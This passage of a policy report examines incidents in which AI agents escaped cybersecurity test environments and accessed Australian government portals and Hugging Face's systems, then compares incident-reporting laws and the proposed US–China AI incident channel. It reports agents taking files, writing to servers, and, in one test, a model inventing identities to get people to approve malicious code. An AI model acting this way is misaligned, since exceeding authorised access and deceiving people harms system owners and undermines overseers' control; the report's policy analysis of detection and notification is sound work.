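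The other Australian bodies also had to wait. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The last notice went out on the day of Albanese's announcement.

### Two weeks inside the Australian government

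Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff found the email after about 35 hours. They began testing the claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, and confirmed it the next day. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were the two bodies best placed to see why the case mattered, but they learned of it nine days after the email arrived, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

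A later review by the prime minister's department, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but also found fault with the government's response. The government's procedures for malicious attacks were good but not designed for an event like this one. Technical staff treated the email as a report of a website flaw, which it was, but nobody considered early on what it meant that a company's AI system had exploited the flaw by itself.

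A named point of contact might have saved several days, but it would not have been enough by itself. Many nuclear contact points don't confirm the IAEA's test messages, and an official who received the warning would have needed to know whom else to tell.

### What is disputed

Albanese called the event a hack, and Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence", according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). OpenAI called it unauthorised access and said it was accidental. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, objected to the word "hack" because the portal existed to give statistics to the public. The objection is weak because the model also took internal files that the portal did not offer to anyone.

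The same post noted that OpenAI's published account did not support Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to a government server. OpenAI had mentioned a small test file in its email two weeks earlier, but the email was not yet public. Much of the first day's argument was therefore about facts both sides already had in writing. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model had written files.

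It is still unresolved whether anyone broke Australian law. Computer crime laws usually require intent, and OpenAI says it had none. The review recommended 18 measures and raised, as one option, a new offence of "failure to prevent" such an incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

### What Australia did next

A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI said it would support mandatory reporting. It is also funding a task force of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year.

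On 10 November, 47 days after the public learned of the breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. The one on reporting was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". News headlines that day, including Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), went further and announced that Australia would make companies report AI breaches and would create a regulator. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so a company whose agent entered an Australian website today would still have no AI-specific duty to tell the government.

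### Other agents that left their test environments

The July incident that prompted OpenAI's search was more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers when the models escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where researchers share AI models. According to the blogger Dubach, the agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it did not know whose agent it was. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, in The Record, reports that OpenAI came forward five days later.

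OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. In its August technical report, OpenAI admitted that staff had missed several earlier signs that models were escaping from their tests, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). The Medicare access happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed that access at once, it would have had good reason to cut its models off from the internet before the attack.

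It is unclear how much the American government knew. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. But when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House's cyber office nor OpenAI replied before publication. Alabama has since opened an investigation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

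Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has disclosed four cases in which Claude reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case, somebody had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. In separate tests, AI agents read confidential files at Indian businesses. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Sydney hearing that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days, a promise it has not yet had to keep in Australia.

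By mid-October, the incidents had led the European Commission to ask both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

### What the reporting laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

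- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but the code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 does, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A signatory must send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under the code, the time runs from when the company finds out, not from when the accident happens; the Notification Convention leaves the starting point open.

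California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers of very large models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths and injuries from stolen models or from models that escape control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

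New York's RAISE Act uses definitions close to California's but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reports, which go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

China's shortest reporting deadlines are in its cybersecurity rules rather than in an AI law. Under measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant incidents within one hour, and most other network operators have four hours. The reports go to Chinese regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police. Whoever runs the damaged network must report, so if a foreign AI agent entered a Chinese government portal, the duty would fall on the portal's operator, provided the operator noticed and the damage was great enough. A separate 2023 rule requires companies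 that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to report illegal content, which has little to do with accidents.

| Rule | In force in early December 2026? | First report due | Recipient | Duty to warn the affected foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | 2 to 15 days | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | None outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State emergency office, or another authority if urgent | None |
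| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours | State financial regulator | None |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Yes | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Chinese authorities | None |

EU law comes closest to a duty to warn across borders, because it requires American companies to report to a foreign authority, the AI Office. But the duty applies because they offer their models in Europe, and nothing obliges the AI Office to pass their reports on to a country such as Australia. California's emergency office may share reports with the federal government but doesn't have to, and the state's law does not mention foreign governments.

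### The laws applied to the Medicare case

Time limits were not the main gap. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. Counting from that date, New York's deadline would have been 15 August, the European code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach 17 August, and California's 27 August. Even the latest of these would have fallen two weeks before OpenAI's email.

However, the incident probably did not trigger any of these laws. Nobody died, nothing important stopped working, and the statistics were not about identifiable people. California's clause on deceptive models might apply if the model had hidden its actions from OpenAI, but the company has not reported this, and there would still be no clear link to a catastrophe.

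Another gap in the European rule is that the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exception puts the OpenAI and Anthropic tests outside the Act. But the exception does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this includes testing an agent with live access to other people's websites. That argument could fail, because the Act defines the phrase fairly narrowly.

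All these reports would also have gone to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, who would not have had to tell anyone in Canberra about the breach there. The US federal government might not have known about it at all, and it can't use ordinary diplomatic messages or the new US–China incident channel to warn another country about something a company has kept to itself.

Australia's proposal has a better trigger for reporting. It would cover "misaligned behaviour", meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, and cyber incidents caused by agents, even if nobody was harmed. It would therefore have covered the Medicare case. It would also produce many more reports. Officials took nine days to pass on one email, so they would need a way to pick out the serious reports.

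### Who could have noticed from outside

In the Medicare case, no outsider is known to have played the part that Forsmark played in 1986:

| | Chernobyl | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Those responsible knew what had happened | About 30 hours | At most 54 days |
| They then stayed silent for | About 38 hours | At least 29 days |
| First detection by an outsider | About 56 hours | None |
| Affected government or agency told directly | No advance notice to Sweden | 83 days |
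| Public told | 68 hours | 97 days |

Services Australia was best placed to notice, since the model was using its server, but it is not known to have seen anything until it read OpenAI's email. The country's signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, did not know either. On 24 July, five weeks after an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, the agency published a notice about the risks of AI agents that used the Hugging Face attack, also by an OpenAI agent, as its example (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

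Outsiders can detect such an event, as Hugging Face did when it found the intruder and shut it out before OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an AI agent, but not whose. Swedish scientists could trace Chernobyl's fallout within hours from the direction of the wind. An agent's traffic, however, can pass through other companies' services, as it did at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the address it arrives from may reveal nothing about the developer. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face and the FBI might have taken much longer to trace the agent to OpenAI.

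Hugging Face's discovery also led indirectly to the disclosure of the Medicare case. OpenAI made its admission within days of Hugging Face's announcement, then searched its old records, which led to the email to Canberra. Outside detection of one accident can therefore lead to the discovery of others, if the company looks for them honestly. OpenAI says its review will go back to November 2025, but outsiders cannot easily check how complete it is. When OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

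The Australian committee's idea of placing independent experts inside the companies would help with this. Like the IAEA's teams at Ukraine's nuclear plants, the experts would see only what their hosts let them see. They would still be better placed than a website's owner to detect a model escaping control within its developer's own computers. Unlike an agent's break-in to somebody else's server, such an escape may leave no traces that an outsider could find.

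## Opening a channel between rivals: the US–China agreement of 2026

The United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents in the same week that Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach. The agreement is the closest thing rival governments have to a Notification Convention for AI, but so far its public terms are one sentence in each government's list of summit results.

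### From Beijing to Shenzhen

During President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. The two countries had held no official talks on the subject since May 2024, under President Biden, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In July, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at a first round in September.

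Bessent proposed the alert system in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September to a Chinese delegation led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy. Bessent left export controls on AI chips out of the proposal. By the next morning, Beijing had not said whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days after the proposal and ended on 25 September. At 11:29 p.m. that day, five days after the proposal, the White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own list the next day.

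On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump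 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that a week later neither side had explained how this would work. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, about keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. They will probably have to settle tariff cuts there, as well as the future of a trade truce that they extended by only two months in September. Unlike these trade issues, the incident channel has no deadline.

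### What the two governments published

The American passage appears word for word in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese one is the seventh point in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), between cooperation against drugs and the lease of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The two texts are nearly identical, so officials must have agreed most of the wording beforehand. They differ in three places:

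| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI". The governments probably mean the same thing, but a lawyer would want to settle the point, because engineers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers.

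More importantly, neither government's text says that it would "warn", "alert" or "notify" the other, and neither limits the channel to "serious" incidents. That language comes from Bessent, who said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would allow warnings without requiring them, much like the "may notify" article that rescued the Notification Convention in August 1986.

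Bessent's reference to each side's own models raises another difficulty. If an agent of unknown origin attacked a Chinese company, as happened to Hugging Face, the company would need its government to ask Washington about the agent, but nothing published so far provides for such inquiries.

Set beside the Notification Convention, the gaps look like this:

| | Notification Convention | US–China incident channel |
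|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and could matter for safety there | None published |
| Who sends and receives | A named point of contact in each state, at any hour | None published |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | None published; Bessent spoke of prompt warnings |
| After the first message | Further details, updates and answers to questions | None published |
| Legal form | Treaty | Announcement after a summit |

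Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noticed the missing trigger within hours of the White House's release. The Treasury and a vice-premier for the economy negotiated the channel, but it doesn't follow that their offices will run it.

The channel does not seem to be working yet. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as still under development. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting a week later mentioned neither the channel nor a session of the new dialogue, although both governments had promised a session for November. By 5 December neither government had announced an opening date, a contact office or a test message. They may have made more progress in private, but companies and other governments can't plan around a channel that nobody has confirmed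 exists.

### Why they agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue, before OpenAI's models entered the Australian portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July. These accidents therefore could not have frightened the two governments into talking.

In May 2026, Washington was worried about how capable the new AI models were. Anthropic's Mythos and similar models were forcing the White House to rethink an AI policy that had focused on staying ahead of China, according to QOSHE's *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (2026), a reprinted article from that month.

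Accidents are more likely to have influenced the channel itself, which Bessent proposed in September. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been public for two months. Reports had also emerged in August that an Anthropic model, during a British security test, had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited the growing number of such incidents as one reason the long gap in talks was remarkable. The Medicare breach probably mattered less. Albanese announced it four days after Bessent's proposal, so it could have influenced the proposal only if Washington had heard about it privately.

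None of these incidents is known to have damaged anything in China, and no Chinese accident is known to have damaged anything in the United States, so neither government had a grievance like Sweden's in 1986. Both governments also gave reasons for talking that don't require an accident to have happened. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and Xi spoke in Washington of guarding against the misuse of AI.

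In the weeks before the summit, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla then called for stricter regulation, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that stricter rules would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media suspected a plot to help America. Both governments had softened their language by the time Xi arrived.

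Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). In early September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. But this theory explains the talks better than it explains the channel, because a country that thinks it is losing has little to gain from a line for reporting its own accidents.

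Experts had prepared the ground, as Eklund had before 1986. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Venice and called for agreements on emergency preparedness under which national AI authorities would report incidents to one another. Their statement went much further than the channel does, since it also covered model registration and emergency plans.

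The summits were probably the most direct cause of the agreement. Four meetings between the same two leaders in one year create a steady need for things to announce. The Chinese list of eight results, for example, includes a reminder that the countries were allies in the Second World War. A communication channel suited the occasion because it didn't require either side to give up anything it valued. The incidents of the summer probably made an alert line an obvious choice. But the two countries agreed on a sentence in five days without an accident, so the agreement doesn't show that an accident can bring rivals together.

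### The hotline, the 1971 agreement and the risk reduction centres

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader could take most of a day to reach the American president in translation. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. Each side wrote in its own language, to avoid hasty translations, and operators sent test messages every hour.

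The Soviet–American link opened in 1963, 71 days after the signing. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the White House announced the US–China channel. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 negotiators had already settled the cable route and the equipment when they signed. But the 1963 link does show that the technical work on such a line need not take long.

A link alone doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union added obligations on 30 September 1971 in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, often called the accidents agreement, which took effect the same day. Each side must tell the other immediately in three situations, provided that the event could create a risk of nuclear war:

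- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon
- the detection of unidentified objects by its missile warning system
- signs of interference with that system or its communications

A country whose own weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. Each country must announce in advance any test missile that will leave its territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may ask the other for information. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

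This is close to what an AI agreement would need. It covers accidents, unauthorised events and interference by unknown parties. But the government with the problem decides whether to report it, as under the Notification Convention. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer judged it a false alarm. The Soviet government is not known to have told the United States, and outsiders learned of the episode only in the 1990s. Soviet lawyers could have argued that there was no risk to report once the officer had dismissed the alarm.

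Three years later, the Soviet government acted differently. On 3 October 1986, a week after governments adopted the nuclear conventions in Vienna, an explosion in a missile tube crippled a Soviet submarine near Bermuda. Gorbachev informed Reagan before the public announcement the next morning. The accidents agreement had not changed, but the Soviet leadership had just suffered badly for its silence over Chernobyl.

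By then American senators, chiefly Sam Nunn and John Warner, had been arguing for permanent offices to handle warnings below the level of presidents. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on 15 September 1987, and the centres began work the following spring. The American centre was in the State Department and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry.

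To send a message, an official in one capital fills in a standard form, for example with the planned date of a missile launch and the missile's launch and impact areas. The centre sends the form over a dedicated link to its counterpart, where staff on duty day and night translate it and pass it to the officials who need it, without anyone having to hold a conversation. At first the centres were required to handle only notices of missile launches, but either side could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. Later arms control treaties greatly increased the number of messages.

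The routine has survived very bad relations. In 2023 Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States and stopped sending most of the notices the treaty required, but said it would still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it sent a notice shortly before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. Russia clearly didn't want the United States to mistake that launch for something worse, and a shared interest of this kind probably keeps a channel open better than friendship does.

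In 2013 Obama and Putin agreed to use the centres for notices about serious cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to send Russia a warning about hacking aimed at the American election. The warning arrived promptly, but it could not settle the dispute, because Russia denied responsibility.

Nuclear warnings are also easier to organise than AI warnings in one respect, because a government that orders a missile test knows the date, whereas OpenAI did not notice for weeks that its model had entered the Australian portal.

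### Trust, chips and unanswered calls

A government that reports an AI accident also shows its rival what its models can do and where its companies' safeguards failed. Officials in either capital would expect the other side to exploit this, as the State Department hoped to do after Chernobyl. The rival also has to decide whether to believe the report. Bessent said after Shenzhen that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that America's lead was the best defence. If an agent built in China then shut down an American network and Beijing called it an accident, many people in Washington would suspect an excuse. But a channel would be most useful in that situation, because without a message they would have even more reason to assume an attack.

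Chip controls could disrupt the channel. The September proposal left them out, which probably helped Beijing agree so quickly. But on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the summit, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed these measures among the main threats to the improved relations. Because the channel is only a political promise, either government could let it lapse in retaliation without breaking a treaty.

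China has also cut off military channels during disputes. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between defence ministers, and Beijing refused. American diplomats had struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times Washington had used a hotline to Beijing, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

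One likely reason is that Chinese officials need instructions from senior leaders before they can discuss a crisis with foreigners, so they can't have the conversation that a hotline call requires. Staff can receive a written notice, confirm it and pass it upwards without taking a position, which makes the risk reduction centres a better model for this relationship than the hotline.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more hopeful about the September summit. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he said that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. The two militaries also agreed that month to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which supports his reading.

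Trump's own position is harder to reconcile with a working alert system. At the time of the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails for AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A rule requiring American companies to report accidents quickly to the US government would be one such guardrail, and without it the government may often have nothing to tell China.

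## Drafting notification and assistance terms for AI accidents

Researchers have already drafted much of what the US–China incident channel lacks. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed test of when a country should involve others. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published provisional recommendations by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Ruhl (2024) had already argued for a broader agreement in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the legal website Lawfare. All three cover warnings in much more detail than emergency help.

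### The trigger

Gomez and colleagues compared California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with emergency rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear power. From 27 candidate factors they chose eight criteria and turned them into a series of questions. An official works through these in order and either *escalates* the incident (brings in other countries), issues an *alert* (shares information or offers support) or *discards* it:

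1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Do the rules cover that kind of system?
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a dangerous model, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop a system? A single yes means escalation, even if nobody has been hurt.
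4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, officials add up the harm from those within about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has any kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it spreading across borders so that other countries must help to stop it? If so, escalate.
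7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could recur in other developers' or countries' systems? If so, issue an alert.

The team tried the questions on ten real or alleged incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
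| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualised images of people without consent, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database of AI agents' accounts in under three minutes | Alert |
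| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unknown | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police about a user who later attacks a school | Discard |

The questions worked best for single events in which AI had a clear role, and badly for harm that builds up from many small cases. Neither the Grok images nor the distress among ChatGPT users clearly reached level 4, because the scale mostly measures tangible losses. Because that distress is continuous and isn't confined to one country, it would stay escalated indefinitely under question 6.

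The paper also contradicts itself. In one passage the severity question catches the Grok case, and in another the cross-border question does. The Israeli case fails because it is military, although the written rules exclude no field. If the questions were hard to apply consistently in the paper itself, they will be harder for a duty officer to apply at 3 a.m.

Elmgren and Koh instead use a single definition, under which an AI incident is a discrete event where a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". This rules out slow problems and would produce few notifications. But the government with the problem would decide what counts as large-scale, much as governments decide what is significant under the Notification Convention.

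*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated one-page memo, sets numerical thresholds: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. Numerical thresholds leave less to argue about, but these are poorly chosen. Many ordinary business failures cost more than $200,000, while the theft of a dangerous model would meet none of the three conditions until someone used the model.

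An AI agreement could take a better approach from global health rules, which require governments to report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new human influenza, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues took their third question from this list. The agreement could name a few events in the same way, such as stolen weights, a system its developer can't stop, or an agent that enters another country's computers without permission. A company can recognise these without knowing how much harm followed. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva security institute GCSP, says American state laws and Chinese rules already share the principle that companies must not conceal serious safety problems. The two countries don't yet share a list of events to report.

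### The deadline

The memo sets a deadline of 48 hours after the incident. This rule is simple, but a company can't meet it if it doesn't know what its model has done. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies tell their own government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. A company can meet that deadline, but it can also postpone it by not looking for incidents. Drafters could count the time from when the company knew or should have known of the incident, and require it to monitor its agents so that there is a basis for judging what it should have known.

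Elmgren and Koh propose no deadline for governments, since their channel would be voluntary. They do object that the existing military telephone link between Washington and Beijing is slow, requiring 48 hours' notice for a call.

Some accidents will spread faster than anyone can send a warning. Gomez and colleagues cite a study in which a single manipulated image could compromise up to a million connected AI agents. They also cite the stock market crash of 2010, when trading programs briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. After that crash, regulators relied on automatic trading halts rather than faster communication. AI companies need similar safeguards on their own computers. OpenAI has added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*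 (2026).

### What a message should contain

Under the memo, a government would send a short summary with the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its effects, the next steps and a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. The card for a public model is usually public already, but a rival could learn what a company is about to release from the card for an experimental model, like the one in the Medicare case.

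Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts about the incident and keep out intelligence, disputes over AI policy and accusations about who was responsible. They suggest building a standard form from existing templates, such as the OECD's. A standard form limited to technical facts should make messages easier to send, but it would not tell a victim whose agent it was, which is what the victim most wants to know. An agreement should therefore at least let a government ask this and get the answer "ours", "not ours" or "we don't know yet".

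OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows why one message can't serve every reader. According to Information Age, it explained that the model could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, with no password. The portal's owner needed to know this in order to repair it. Sent to dozens of governments before the repair, the same sentence would have helped anyone who wanted to break in. A two-part message avoids the problem:

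| Part | Recipients | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Every government at risk | Time, type of event, kind of system affected, whether it is still going on, whether the public can use the model, a number to call |
| Technical details | The owner of the affected system and its national cyber agency | The weakness, the accounts and addresses involved, the files touched, how to check for intruders |
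| Withheld | | Weights, ways around a model's safeguards, instructions for weapons, test scores |

Even the first notice shows a rival what the agent could do, but the rival will often have learned this from the attack.

### The point of contact

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, since it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests new models with their developers, would supply the expertise. In Beijing, either the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, or the regulator would lead. The regulator understands the technology and is close to the top leadership, so it might get instructions faster. Earlier calls have gone unanswered because officials were waiting for instructions.

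Choosing an office will be harder than it sounds. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies that have some role in governing advanced AI, none of them clearly in charge of reducing risks with China, and describes a similar problem in Beijing. But the drafters need only one office that answers at any hour and has a list of officials to contact, so they don't have to settle who governs AI.

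That office also needs practice. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal incident reports. Elmgren and Koh want both to go through the same channel, so that officials also use it when nothing is wrong.

### Military systems

Ruhl wants a hotline that covers both civilian and military AI. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States needs to tell China quickly that the drone's actions are unintended. Elmgren and Koh would have civilians run the channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. They would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels.

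*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, comes closer to Ruhl. It proposes a standing dialogue with military and non-military subgroups to agree on definitions and notification procedures and to review incidents afterwards. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as the drone.

This division seems workable for drones and ships. It works less well for cyberattacks, where the victim may not know for days whether an agent belongs to an army, a company or a criminal. A civilian channel should therefore accept warnings about any agent of unknown origin, and officials can move the case later. For military systems, states could also use the 1986 solution, which combined a clause saying that states "may" notify with public promises by the main powers.

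### How a government learns what a company knows

Gomez and colleagues call the central difficulty "detection asymmetry". Developers see nearly all the early signs of an AI accident but have the least reason to report them, while the people who could judge the harm don't see what caused it. A treaty would therefore have to oblige governments to require reports from companies, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does for reactor operators.

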